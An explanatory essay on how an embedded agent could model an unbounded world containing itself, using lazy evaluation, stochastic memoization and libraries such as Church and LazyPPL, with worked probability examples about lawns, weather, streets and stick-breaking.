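# How agents can model unbounded worlds that contain themselves, using lazy probabilistic programs

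## How could an agent hold a model of a world larger than itself?

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same material as its surroundings and smaller than the whole. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents, but the standard theories of rational choice describe a reasoner who stands outside a problem, receives observations through one channel and sends actions through another. Researchers in agent foundations, the field that studies reasoning and action in general terms, therefore ask how a model that fits inside an agent could accurately describe the world that contains the agent. One proposed answer comes from programming-language theory. A short program can describe an endless world, even one that contains a machine running that same program, as long as we don't try to compute the whole world at once.

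In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so they argue that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She would also have to model her own brain. A fully detailed model would have to include a self-model as big as Emmy herself, as well as the rest of the universe.

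AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is a mathematical counterpart of Alexei. It considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. Ordinary Bayesian learning has a milder version of this problem. It starts with many complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that the observations contradict. If the size argument is right, Emmy has no room for even one correct hypothesis, so she lacks what game theorists call a grain of truth, a non-zero prior probability for the world she is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and its main results also depend on having a grain of truth.

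Two proofs suggest that a capable agent, such as Emmy, has to hold some model of its world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the environment's behaviour from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, though the reconstruction is then less precise. Both reconstructions are approximate, so the proofs don't show that an agent must model its world in every detail.

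### Storage, regress and time

The size argument combines three largely separate difficulties. The world may not fit in the agent's memory (storage). The model may have to contain a model that contains another model, without end (regress). The agent may not be able to work out what its model implies before it has to act (time).

A memory of *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ states. If the rest of the world can be in more states than that, at least two possible worlds must correspond to the same memory state, and the agent cannot tell from memory which of them it inhabits. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this limit in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which every cell changes according to its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world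 is a finite region of the grid. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. A bigger agent can do more, but it is still a finite part of an infinite grid.

In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce described this regress by imagining a perfectly exact map of England drawn on a levelled piece of English ground. *Resemblance made absolutely exact* (Peters, 2008) quotes the passage at length. Because the map lies in England, it must show itself, and the small map it shows must contain a smaller one, and so on without limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the country is 600 kilometres long and the map 600 metres. The map on the map is then 60 centimetres long, the next is 0.6 millimetres, and the sixth is smaller than an atom. Drawing on Georg Cantor's mathematics of infinite sets, Royce held that the series of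 maps is infinite but perfectly orderly, rather than absurd, and that it requires only a surface that can be divided for ever. English soil can't be, so no surveyor could make the map, but that doesn't rule out the idea of a complete self-description.

Minsky writes in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that there is no paradox in a machine having a model of itself that is complete in all detail. A Turing machine (the standard idealised computer, with a read-write head and an unlimited tape) can be built to print a full description of itself and also carry out any other computation, however complicated. Royce's map runs out of room because it is a picture, and every feature of the land needs its own patch of the drawing. A program can produce each nested copy of itself when it is needed, so it doesn't have to store them all at once.

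Self-reference can also make a prediction defeat itself, which is a separate problem that more space for the model would not solve. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will read the map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong.

The most persistent difficulty is time. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a predictor that tries to stay realistic by considering only worlds that a program shorter than *l* bits can specify and that run for at most *t* steps between observations. There are nearly 2ˡ such programs. If *l* is 20, the predictor has about a million programs to run and may spend a million times *t* steps on a single prediction. The world that contains the predictor must also carry out all those steps, so it runs for longer than *t* and is excluded. The predictor therefore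 gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising *t* does not help, because the predictor's own running time rises with it. Storage is not the obstacle, since the program for the real world might well be shorter than 20 bits in this toy setting and still be excluded for being too slow.

Minsky similarly distinguishes the problem of regress from the problem of time. A machine can hold a complete description of itself and, with enough memory, go through all the details of an earlier state that it recorded. But it cannot analyse each of its steps as it takes it, because it would never get past the first.

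### A lawn as a program

A generative model describes a world as a step-by-step random process that could have produced it. If someone writes the process as a program that makes random choices, the result is a probabilistic program. Here is one for a garden, in which `flip(0.2)` stands for a coin that comes up true with probability 0.2:

```
rain      = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.1)
wet       = rain or sprinkler
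```

Running the program once produces one of four kinds of morning. Rain and the sprinkler occur together with probability 0.02, rain alone with probability 0.18, the sprinkler alone with probability 0.08, and neither with probability 0.72.

A query is a question put to the model, such as the probability of rain. With nothing else known, the answer is 0.2. If the gardener sees wet grass, conditioning revises the probabilities to account for that observation. It rules out the dry mornings, which had probability 0.72, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Rain accounts for 0.20 of the remaining 0.28, so its probability rises to about 0.71. If the gardener then learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. A computer can get roughly the same answers by running the program many times and counting the results.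 Of a thousand runs, about 280 will have wet grass, and about 200 of those will have rain.

Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) built Church, a general-purpose language based on these operations. Evaluating a Church program draws a sample from the process it describes, and querying it draws a sample subject to a condition. Their first worked example is a more realistic version of this lawn, in which rain may fail to wet the grass and the grass may be wet for no listed reason. Each variable also has a separate value for each day, so one can ask whether it rained on day 2 given that the grass was wet that day. The program stays the same length however many days there are.

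The emphasis on queries fits Minsky's definition of a model, which is more useful here than the everyday notion of a replica. Minsky says that one thing is a model of another to an observer to the extent that the observer can use it to answer the questions that interest them about the other. By this standard, a model doesn't have to resemble the world or match its size, as long as it correctly answers the questions the observer asks.

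### Describing a world and computing it

Weather tends to persist, and a program can express this by defining each day's rain in terms of the day before:

```
rain(0)   = flip(0.2)
rain(day) = if rain(day - 1) then flip(0.6) else flip(0.1)
```

The second line is recursive because the definition of `rain` uses `rain`. The chance of rain is 0.6 after a wet day and 0.1 after a dry one, and the chance on any given day, with nothing else known, is still 0.2. These two lines define the probability of rain on every day in an infinite sequence, before any day has been sampled. Royce's endless series of maps also has a complete recursive description that fits in one sentence: "A map of England with this same map, shrunk a thousandfold, at such-and-such a spot."

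Describing a world therefore takes far less computation than working out what happens in it, and the size argument doesn't specify which of the two a model has to do. Demski and Garrabrant are right that Emmy cannot model the world in every detail if that means storing a separate value for each detail, but her size alone does not rule out holding a text from which every detail follows. A commenter on the forum version of their essay, *Embedded World-Models*, raised this doubt, asking what assumptions lay behind the claim that an embedded agent cannot hold an exact model. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. They add that this is not what Bayesians usually mean by knowing something, since an ideal Bayesian knows everything that follows from its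 beliefs. Their concession seems to make the puzzle mostly about computing time rather than storage.

(Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The concession moves most of the weight of the puzzle from storage to time.")

Some of the storage problem remains, because the two-line program gives the right probabilities but does not record which days were wet. An agent that wants this record has to observe the weather and store the results. Even under the best possible code, a record of a thousand such days takes about 570 bits on average.

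Short descriptions also exist only for worlds with repeating structure. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Most conceivable worlds are noise in this sense, and the size argument applies to them in full. The Game of Life is an exception because the same small rule applies at every cell, a property that Lewandowski and colleagues call uniform locality. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* notes that photographs and sound recordings of the real world compress well because they do not look or sound like white noise. Besides regular laws, a world needs a starting state with a short description, or the agent must settle for probabilities over starting states.

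In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, a response to Demski and Garrabrant, John Wentworth argues that writing down a model of a world that includes the agent and the model itself is not difficult with lazy evaluation, which computes a value only when it is needed. The difficulty is in answering queries about the model. Some have no well-defined answer or no computable one, and others take longer to answer than the agent has before it must decide.

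Even the weather program has queries that range from easy to unanswerable. Sampling the rain on day 3 takes four coin flips. Sampling it on day 10¹⁸ by going through the days in order would take about thirty years at a billion flips a second, although for this program a little algebra gives the probability at once. The query "on which day does it rain for the last time?" has no answer, because with probability one it always rains again.

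## How can a finite program stand for an infinite random world?

Most programming languages evaluate eagerly, which means they compute each value as soon as they reach its definition. They could not run a program for an endless world, because computing a value with infinitely many parts would never finish. A lazy language such as Haskell first stores a value as a suspended computation and runs it only when something needs the value, which programmers call forcing the value. The result then replaces the suspended computation, so the machine can look it up the next time it is needed.

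Suppose that the garden sprinkler, unlike the rain, is on each day with probability 0.1 independently of every other day. This program describes its entire future:

```
sprinkler() =
    today = flip(0.1)
    later = sprinkler()
    return today followed by later
```

The function calls itself and has no stopping condition. An eager machine would flip for `today`, start on `later`, flip again, start on the next `later`, and never reach a `return`.

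A lazy machine copes. Say that someone writes `days = sprinkler()` and asks for the 3rd and 7th days. The assignment flips nothing and only stores a suspended call. To reach day 3, the machine forces that call and obtains a list with a place for day 1 and a tail, both still suspended. It has no use for day 1's flip, so it leaves that alone and forces the tail, which yields a place for day 2 and another suspended tail. Forcing that one yields a place for day 3, and now the machine makes its first flip, which comes up false, say. For day 7 it carries on from the tail after day 3, opens four more places and makes its second flip. The list now looks like this:

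```
?   ?   off   ?   ?   ?   off   (day 8 onwards: still suspended)
```

The machine has made two flips. Five more are pending, and a single suspended call stands for all the days from the 8th onwards. If someone asks about day 3 again, the machine looks up the stored "off" instead of making a new flip. A list keeps its values automatically, but a random function such as `rain(day)` needs stochastic memoization to do the same.

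### Why the skipped draws make no difference

Skipping five flips is only legitimate if it leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged. Dash, Kaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming*, prove that it does. Write `iid(p)` for an endless stream of independent draws from a probability distribution p, so that `sprinkler()` is the case in which p is `flip(0.1)`. By their Theorem 2.1, the following two programs are equal for any finite list of distinct positions i₁, …, iₙ:

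```
xs = iid(p);  return (xs[i₁], ..., xs[iₙ])

x₁ = draw(p);  ... ;  xₙ = draw(p);  return (x₁, ..., xₙ)
```

Reading n different items from an infinite stream is the same as making n draws. The probability that the sprinkler is on for both day 3 and day 7 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, as if the other days did not exist. The positions have to be distinct because reading day 3 twice gives the same draw both times.

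To prove this, we replace the call to `iid(p)` with its definition, then repeat with the call inside it until the largest position has its own line. For days 3 and 7, this produces seven draws followed by one more call to `iid(p)` for the remaining days. The program returns only two of the seven draws, so the other five and the final call are unused. A law about unused random choices lets us delete all six lines, which leaves the second program. Deleting the final call removes infinitely many draws at once, which is allowed because the law covers any random computation in the language, including one that describes an endless stream.

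Dash and colleagues treat the recursive definition of `iid` as an equation that every implementation must satisfy, rather than as instructions for a particular machine. The second program finishes and the first is equal to it, so an implementation that ran forever on the first would break the equations. In this sense, laziness follows from the laws of probability and is more than a way to save time.

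The law itself is that a random choice whose result nothing uses can be deleted without changing anything. To see why, suppose that a program draws x with probability p(x) and then ignores it, and that the rest of the program returns r with probability q(r). The probability that the whole program returns r is

Σₓ p(x) q(r) = q(r) Σₓ p(x) = q(r)

because the probabilities p(x) add up to one. That is all that "normalised" means, and the argument needs nothing else. If the numbers p(x) were weights that added up to 2, deleting the draw would halve the total, and an endless stream of such draws would have no sensible total at all. This is also why a program cannot skip its observations: each one multiplies the weight of a run by a score, whether or not anything uses the result.

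Ho, Wu and Raad (2026), in *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, state the same law for a single coin, where flipping it and ignoring the outcome is equivalent to not flipping it. They add a second law, that two draws can be swapped if neither depends on the other, and suggest that these two laws arguably characterise probability among the side effects a program can have. A lazy machine also relies on the second law, because it makes its draws in the order they are requested, and someone might ask about day 7 first.

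A program can skip a random choice if it never uses the result, but it can't make the choice again instead of storing the result. *Probability monads with submonads of deterministic states* (2022) calls a computation discardable if dropping it makes no difference, and deterministic if it is also copyable, meaning that running it twice is the same as running it once and copying the result. A random flip is not copyable, because two separate runs of `flip(0.1)` agree with probability 0.82, while a single stored result always agrees with itself. A lazy machine that didn't store its results would only be slower in ordinary arithmetic, where it would compute the same numbers again, but in a random world it could get a different result for the same choice.

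### A supply of randomness that can always be split

An ordinary simulator reads its random numbers from a list, in order. That works badly when nobody knows in advance which draws will happen. If a program contains the endless sprinkler stream and then one more flip, for whether the gardener is at home, the stream needs every entry on the list, so none is left for the flip.

Dash and colleagues use an infinite tree instead. Every node holds a random number between 0 and 1 and has infinitely many branches below it. Whenever a program performs one computation and then another, their Haskell library splits the tree in two. The earlier computation gets the first branch and everything below it, and the later one gets the root and all the other branches. Each part is again an infinite tree of independent random numbers, so either can be split again, any number of times. The mathematics only requires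 a supply of randomness that can be split into two equally good supplies. A list would also work, with alternate entries going to each computation, but a tree is easier to split.

Suppose `flip(0.1)` checks whether the number at the top of its tree is below 0.1. Day 1 of the sprinkler stream uses the number at the top of the first branch, and the rest of the stream gets the second branch, which it divides in the same way. The path to day 2's number is therefore the second branch and then the first. The path to day 7's number takes the second branch six times and then the first. Each day has a fixed address in the tree, so day 7 gets the same number whether the machine looks up day 3 before it, after it, or never.

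The tree is also lazy, so the computer creates each node only when the program reaches it and never has to store an infinite tree. The module *Control.Monad.Bayes.Sampler.Lazy* brings the same design to monad-bayes, another Haskell library. It grows the tree from one random seed, splitting the seed whenever the tree branches. A 64-bit seed can produce only 2⁶⁴ different trees, so in practice the program uses an approximation of the ideal random tree.

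In the law about unused choices, "without changing anything" means without changing the program's probabilities. Deleting an unused flip moves the later computations to different parts of the tree, so a run from the same seed may well come out differently. Dash and colleagues therefore count two random computations as the same when every numerical quantity one could calculate from their results has the same average, even if they use their seeds differently.

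### An endless path seen through a short window

The sprinkler stream has one place for each day, numbered in advance. In a Poisson process the places themselves are random. Imagine daisies growing along an endless path that starts at the garden gate. There is one daisy per metre on average, and what grows in one stretch has no bearing on what grows in another. The gaps between neighbouring daisies then follow an exponential distribution, in which a gap is longer than t metres with probability e⁻ᵗ. A few lines describe every daisy on the path:

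```
daisies(start) =
    gap  = exponential(1)
    next = start + gap
    return next followed by daisies(next)
```

To count the daisies in the first metre, the machine takes positions from the list `daisies(0)` until one is beyond 1. If the gaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the daisies stand at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.6 metres. The machine has to generate the third daisy to determine that it is outside the first metre, and then it stops with a count of two. It always draws one more gap than there are daisies in that metre, or two gaps on average.

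We can work out the probabilities for the window by hand, and the rest of the infinite path does not affect them. The window is empty if the first gap is longer than a metre, which has probability e⁻¹, or about 0.368. For exactly one daisy, at a distance s from the gate, the next gap has to be longer than 1 − s. The density for this is e⁻ˢ × e⁻⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾ = e⁻¹ for every s, and adding it up over the metre gives 0.368 again. The same reasoning gives e⁻¹/k! for k daisies. LazyPPL, the library by Dash and colleagues, includes this program among its introductory examples. The example runs it 10,000 times and lists the approximate results to expect: no points in 0.3679 of the runs, one point in 0.3679, two in 0.1839 and three in 0.0613.

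A window a million metres from the gate has the same distribution of counts. But reaching it takes a lot of computation, as reaching a distant day does in the weather program, because each daisy's position depends on all the gaps before it, about a million of them. Lazy evaluation skips only what the answer does not depend on, and a program can easily make an answer depend on more than it has to. Since separate metres are independent, a programmer could instead write a program that generates each metre on its own and goes straight to the millionth.

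### Cutting the world off by hand

A programmer could avoid infinite lists by giving the process a limit. Dash and colleagues write a version of the Poisson program with an upper bound, which returns a finite list as soon as a point falls beyond it. For one fixed window, this version gives the same probabilities as the lazy one, but it causes problems when the process becomes part of a larger model.

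They use a Poisson process to build a random function out of straight pieces. Each point of the process marks where one piece ends and the next begins, and there are 0.2 points per unit of length on average. To plot such a function f from 0 to 6, a programmer can cut the process off at 6. But suppose the programmer then defines g(x) = f(2x) and plots g over the same range. The value of g at 6 is the value of f at 12, so the plot needs the pieces of f as far as 12, but the truncated process has no points beyond 6. On average there should be 1.2 points between 6 and 12, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 0.7. So about seven in ten plots of g are missing at least one break, and the programmer gets no warning because the curve still looks plausible.

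Doubling the limit fixes this plot, but the next change to the model will need another correction, possibly in a part of the program that someone else wrote. If the squeezing factor is random and has no maximum, no limit is high enough. In the lazy version, only the plotting routine has a limit. Plotting g at 6 forces f at 12, which forces the points as far as 12, so the programmer who wrote the Poisson process doesn't need to know how far the points will be needed.

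Some infinite objects have no obvious cut-off point. In stick-breaking, a method for dividing data into an unknown number of groups, a program breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off the rest, and so on without end. Each piece stands for a group, and its length is the probability that an item belongs to that group. A common shortcut is to stop when the remaining stick is shorter than some small number, such as 0.001. The chance that any of ten items belongs in the discarded remainder is then about 1%, but with ten thousand items, about ten belong there. Dash and colleagues point out that a suitable cut-off depends on the rest of the model. A lazy program needs no cut-off, because it picks a random point on the stick for each item and makes only as many breaks as it takes to reach that point.

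Truncation by hand is still the most widely used approach, according to *LazyHMC* (Crăciun, Ong and colleagues, 2026). It turns the infinite model into a finite one, so statisticians can apply methods they understand well. Alternatively, the program can record the random choices it has needed so far and add new ones as they come up. This avoids the approximation but mixes bookkeeping into what should be a plain description of the world.

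Crăciun and colleagues trace a lazy example, a function with infinitely many flat steps, which they compare with six data points. In one state of the model, the second step continues past the last data point, so the machine evaluates two steps and leaves the rest suspended. In another, the second step ends just before the last data point, so the machine has to evaluate a third. How much of the world exists depends on how the random choices came out as well as on what someone asked.

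One drawback of laziness is that suspended computations take up memory, which Dash and colleagues found to be a concern with larger models. One of their models, which searches for programs that fit some data, typically needed more than 8 gigabytes to produce a million samples.

### What a finite text settles

Lazy evaluation for random worlds goes back at least to *Effective Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Programs* (Koller, McAllester and Pfeffer, 1997). They added random choices to a general-purpose functional language with recursion and structured data, so that a program describes a probability distribution over a possibly infinite set of objects. They also gave an algorithm that computes conditional probabilities exactly, rather than estimating them from samples. The algorithm halts precisely when every possible run of the program and the query halts under lazy evaluation.

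Under eager evaluation, no run of the sprinkler program would halt, so the algorithm couldn't answer even a question about day 3. Under lazy evaluation, a question about days 3 and 7 has four possible runs, all of which halt, and the exact answer is 0.81 for both days off, 0.09 for each of the two mixed cases and 0.01 for both on. But the condition requires every possible run to halt. If the question is on which day the sprinkler first comes on, the run in which it never does has probability zero but still keeps the exact algorithm of Koller and colleagues from halting. A program that samples the days in order, by contrast, will stop after ten of them on average.

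Answers to separate questions describe a single world only if they are consistent. The joint probabilities for days 3 and 7 must agree with those for day 3 alone, and they must not depend on which day comes first in the question. Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard result in probability theory, shows that if the probabilities for all finite sets of ordinary numerical variables meet these two conditions, exactly one probability distribution over the infinite whole matches them. The laws of lazy programs ensure both conditions. Unused draws can be deleted, so the probabilities for a larger set agree with those for a smaller one, and draws can be reordered, so the order of the days doesn't matter. Dash and colleagues use the same theorem to give their infinite seed tree a definite distribution.

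A four-line program therefore determines the probability of any pattern of sprinkling over any finite set of days. The chance that the sprinkler stays off throughout a given thirty-day month is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, whether that month is the next one or a billion years away. The memory needed to run the program depends on how much of the list someone has asked for, because the infinite remainder is stored as a single suspended call.

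For some worlds, "finite" has to mean finitely many values rather than a region of finite size. The Wiener process, an idealised model of a particle's jittery motion, involves infinitely many random choices in every interval of time, however short. LazyPPL can still represent it, because a plot of one second of the motion needs the particle's position at only finitely many moments, and the program defines the joint probabilities of those positions for any choice of moments.

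## What keeps a world consistent when it is generated on demand?

A lazy list stores each value in its own place, so a second look finds the same value. An ordinary function stores nothing. Suppose that an endless street runs past the garden, and one line of a program describes its houses, each of them red or white:

```
red(house) = flip(0.5)
```

House 12 has no fixed colour in this program. Each time a visitor looks at it, the machine runs the definition again and flips a new coin, so the colour changes between one look and the next half the time. The chance that it stays the same through ten looks is about 1 in 500.

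McAllester, Milch and Goodman (2008), in *Random-World Semantics and Syntactic Independence for Expressive Languages*, describe the same failure with a function that assigns colours to balls. A language has random-evaluation semantics if it makes a new random choice each time it evaluates an expression. "House 12 is red and house 12 is not red" can then be true, because each half gets its own flip. In the street program this happens a quarter of the time. Random-world semantics instead assigns probabilities to whole worlds, and every statement is either true or false in each world. A contradiction is false in every world, so its probability is zero.

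The weather program has the same fault, but it is harder to notice. Its line for `rain(day)` calls `rain(day - 1)`, and every call starts again from day 0. A question about one day still gets the right answer, 0.2. The probability of rain on both day 3 and day 4 should be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, but the program gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This happens because the call for day 4 generates its own day 3, independent of the one in the question.

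### One draw for each argument

Memoization, which stores a function's result for each argument and looks it up on later calls, is an old technique for saving time. Goodman and colleagues point out that in a random program it also changes the meaning. Two flips of a fair coin agree half the time, but two calls to a memoized flip always agree. Their language Church has an operation for this called `mem`, which repairs the street:

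```
red = mem(house -> flip(0.5))
```

The technique is called stochastic memoization because the function is random. The storing itself always happens. Kaddar and Staton (2023), in *A Model of Stochastic Memoization and Name Generation in Probabilistic Programming*, illustrate it with a function f that returns a random number between 0 and 1:

| | f(0) | f(1) | f(0) | f(2) | f(1) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
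| Without memoization | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| With memoization | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The type of an operation states what goes in and what comes out. If `Prob b` stands for a probability distribution over values of type b, the type of `mem` is

```
mem : (a -> Prob b) -> Prob (a -> b)
```

`mem` takes a separate distribution for each argument, such as a coin for each house, and returns a single distribution over complete functions, each of which assigns a colour to every house on the street. For a street of two houses, `mem` turns two fair coins into four possible colourings with probability 0.25 each. Once the program has drawn one of them, `red` is an ordinary function with no randomness.

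The defining law of `mem` holds for any argument x₀:

```
mem(f) =
    y0   = draw(f(x0))
    rest = mem(f)
    return (x -> if x = x0 then y0 else rest(x))
```

By this law, memoizing a function is the same as drawing its value at x₀, memoizing it everywhere else, and returning a function that combines the two. To find the probability that houses 12 and 40 are both red, we apply the law at house 12 and then to `rest` at house 40. This leaves two flips and a memoized function for all the other houses. Nothing uses that function, so we can delete it, as with the tail of the sprinkler list, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the question mentions house 12 twice, both mentions refer to the same y₀.

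Church's formal definition has `mem` draw a value for every possible argument when it creates the function. No computer could do this for an endless street, so the implementation keeps a table of arguments and values and adds an entry when a program first needs it. For a small language, Kaddar and Staton prove that a table filled in gradually gives the same probabilities as one complete from the start.

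### Why the order of looking must not matter

A world generated on demand must give the same answer every time, and the probability of that answer must not depend on which question is asked first. Imagine a program that makes the first house anyone asks about red and all the others white, and stores the results. No house ever changes colour, but house 12 is certainly red if someone asks about it first and certainly white if they ask about house 40 first. The program doesn't define a single probability that house 12 is red, so it doesn't describe a random street. An agent that used it as a model would hold beliefs that depended on which part of the world it thought about first.

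A memoized street passes this test. Each of the four colourings of houses 12 and 40 has probability 0.25, whichever house is queried first. The same holds when the values depend on each other. With `rain` memoized, a query about day 4 makes the machine generate and store days 0 to 3, and a later query about day 3 returns the stored value. The probability of rain on both days is 0.12, whichever day is queried first.

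Programmers call a function pure if it always returns the same value for the same argument, which makes programs easier to reason about. A random function can't be pure, so Goodman and colleagues propose exchangeability instead. Exchangeability requires that when a program evaluates an expression several times in the same environment, the probabilities of the results don't depend on the order of the evaluations. Church needs changeable memory internally to produce random numbers and to keep the tables for `mem`, but Goodman and colleagues argue that exchangeability still holds.

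### Which choices to keep

Some random choices should be made afresh each time. A program that generates random sentences may use the same rule for choosing a noun many times, and if it memoized the rule, every noun would be the same. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), a survey, notes that models such as random grammars need memoization switched off, and that most logic-based languages, unlike Church, don't leave this choice to the programmer. One remedy is to give each use of the rule its own identifier, so that each noun is chosen separately.

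The program detects a repeated question only by comparing its arguments with those already in the table. If it looks up a building's colour under "house 12" in one place and "the corner house" in another, it can get two different colours. The programmer therefore has to decide what counts as the same question.

### Objects that nobody has counted

Because a memoized property is available for any argument, a program can describe objects without listing them or knowing how many there are. Suppose that the street is finite after all, but of unknown length:

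```
red  = mem(house -> flip(0.5))
last = mem(house -> flip(0.1))
```

The street starts at house 1 and ends at the first house for which `last` is true. It has ten houses on average and no maximum length. To find out whether the street contains a red house, a program checks each house in order until it finds a red one or reaches the end. Each house it checks is red with probability 0.5, white and last with probability 0.05, and white but not last with probability 0.45. The chance that the street has no red house is therefore 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11, and the program checks fewer than two houses on average.

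The number of kinds of object may be unknown too. Perhaps several builders worked on the endless street, each with a different fondness for red, and nobody knows how many there were. Stick-breaking handles this by allowing infinitely many builders, most of whom built few houses or none that anyone will ever look at. Each piece of the stick is one builder's share of the houses. If rₖ is the fraction of the remaining stick that the program breaks off at step k, the length of the piece is

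vₖ = rₖ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ₋₁)

The fractions are independent draws from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α), so a large α gives many small pieces. When α is 1, every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the first three fractions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the first three pieces have lengths 0.4, 0.3 and 0.09, and 0.21 of the stick remains unbroken.

Goodman, O’Donnell and Tenenbaum, in *Non-parametric models*, a chapter of an online textbook, turn this into a program that walks along the pieces and flips a coin at each. Adapted to the street, it reads:

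```
fraction = mem(k -> beta(1, α))
pick(k)  = if flip(fraction(k)) then k else pick(k + 1)
builder  = mem(house -> pick(1))
```

For house 12, the machine draws the fraction 0.4 and flips a coin that comes up true with that probability. If the coin comes up false, the machine draws the next fraction, 0.5, and flips a coin with that probability. If this coin comes up true, builder 2 built the house. Given these fractions, the probability of choosing builder 2 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the length of the second piece. For house 40, the machine reuses 0.4 and 0.5 but flips new coins, and it draws a third fraction only if both come up false.

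The program memoizes `fraction` because the builders' shares of the work are lasting facts about the street. It doesn't memoize `pick`, because each house needs a new choice. When α is 1, using `mem` raises the probability q that two houses have the same builder from 1/3 to 1/2. For the builders to match, both houses must stop at the first piece of the stick, or both must pass it and then match on the rest. If the houses share the fraction r, they both stop with probability r² and both pass with probability (1 − r)². Each of these averages 1/3, so q = 1/3 + q/3, which gives 1/2. Without `mem`, each house draws its own fraction, both averages fall to 1/4, and q = 1/4 + q/4 gives 1/3. The houses would then be independent, so knowing who built one wouldn't help predict who built the other.

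To give each builder a character, the program attaches an independent draw from a base distribution to each piece. The draw might be the builder's probability of painting a house red. The result is a random probability distribution over these draws, known as a Dirichlet process. Goodman and colleagues use the same structure to ask whether Alice and Bob belong to the same class of people, given that both are blond and Jim is not. In their program, α is 1 and the proportion of blond people in a class is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Observing the three people's hair raises the probability that Alice and Bob share a class from 0.5 to 8/15, or about 0.53, and lowers it for Alice and Jim to 0.4. The model can use even this small amount of evidence without a limit on the number of classes.

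### Reusing some values and drawing others

Church also has an operation, `DPmem`, that falls between storing every value and storing none. It turns a random function into one that sometimes returns an old value and sometimes draws a new one. After N calls with a given argument, the probability of returning a value that has already come up y times is y/(N + α), and the probability of making a new draw is α/(N + α). When α is 0, the new function behaves like one made with `mem`, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the original function. Goodman and colleagues write `DPmem` in a few lines of Church, using stick-breaking and `mem`.

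Suppose `DPmem`, with α equal to 1, wraps a function that produces a new name each time. The second call repeats the first name with probability 1/2, which is also the chance that two houses have the same builder. If the first two names are the same, the third call repeats them with probability 2/3. The number of different names grows roughly as α times the logarithm of the number of calls, averaging about 3 after ten calls, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million.

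Each result depends on the earlier ones, but the probability of a sequence depends only on how many times each name appears, not on the order. The pattern "A, A, B" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In "A, B, A", the second call makes a new draw with probability 1/2 and the third returns A with probability 1/3, which also gives 1/6.

Goodman and colleagues apply this to their lawn example. Each day gets its probability of rain from a `DPmem` function, so the days fall into types, such as days with cumulus clouds and days with cirrus, and the number of types isn't fixed in advance.

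### A table that grows with every question

Each new question adds at least one entry to the table, and some add many. Asking about rain on day 1,000, for example, makes the weather program store every day from 0 to 1,000. An agent that keeps asking new questions will eventually run out of memory. Deleting an entry is safe only if no later question depends on it. Otherwise the program may generate a different colour for the house the next time someone looks.

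McAllester and colleagues describe a design that could avoid the table. It uses an infinite tree of random numbers, like the seed tree in LazyPPL, but each branch has a name, so house 12 always gets the number on the branch called "house 12". In one of their examples, a child inherits one of two versions of each gene from a parent. The number on the gene's branch determines which version the child inherits, so repeated questions about a gene get the same answer. Answers that depend on separate branches are independent, and a reader can often check this by reading the program.

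A computer that can regenerate any branch from a seed could delete the colour of house 12 and recompute it later. This saves memory but takes more time, especially when the colour depends on a long chain of earlier values. It works only for values that the program generated, not for observations of the real weather.

### When there are too many possible questions

If the possible arguments form a list, as house numbers do, a memoized function is a lazy list with an entry for each argument. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then guarantees a definite distribution over the whole function. This guarantee doesn't hold in every mathematical framework. In the one that *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) uses, even a countable family of independent draws cannot form a random function.

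Some models need functions with uncountably many possible arguments. Kaddar and Staton give the example of a survey that sorts people into an unknown number of clusters and then decides at random whether each cluster supports Brexit. The program names each cluster with a random real number, because two independent draws from a continuous range are equal with probability zero. If the names came from a countable set, at least one would have positive probability and could be drawn twice. A cluster's political view is then a memoized coin flip that takes the cluster's name, which can be any real number, as its argument.

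This is easy to run, since a program looks up only finitely many names. But the type of `mem` describes a distribution over complete functions, with a separate coin flip for every point on the line. Mathematicians call such a function white noise, and it conflicts with standard measure theory, which must assign a length to the set of points where the function is true. Because the flips are independent, that set would fill exactly half of every interval, with probability one. No measurable set can do this, because around almost every point, a small enough interval lies almost entirely inside the set or almost entirely outside it.

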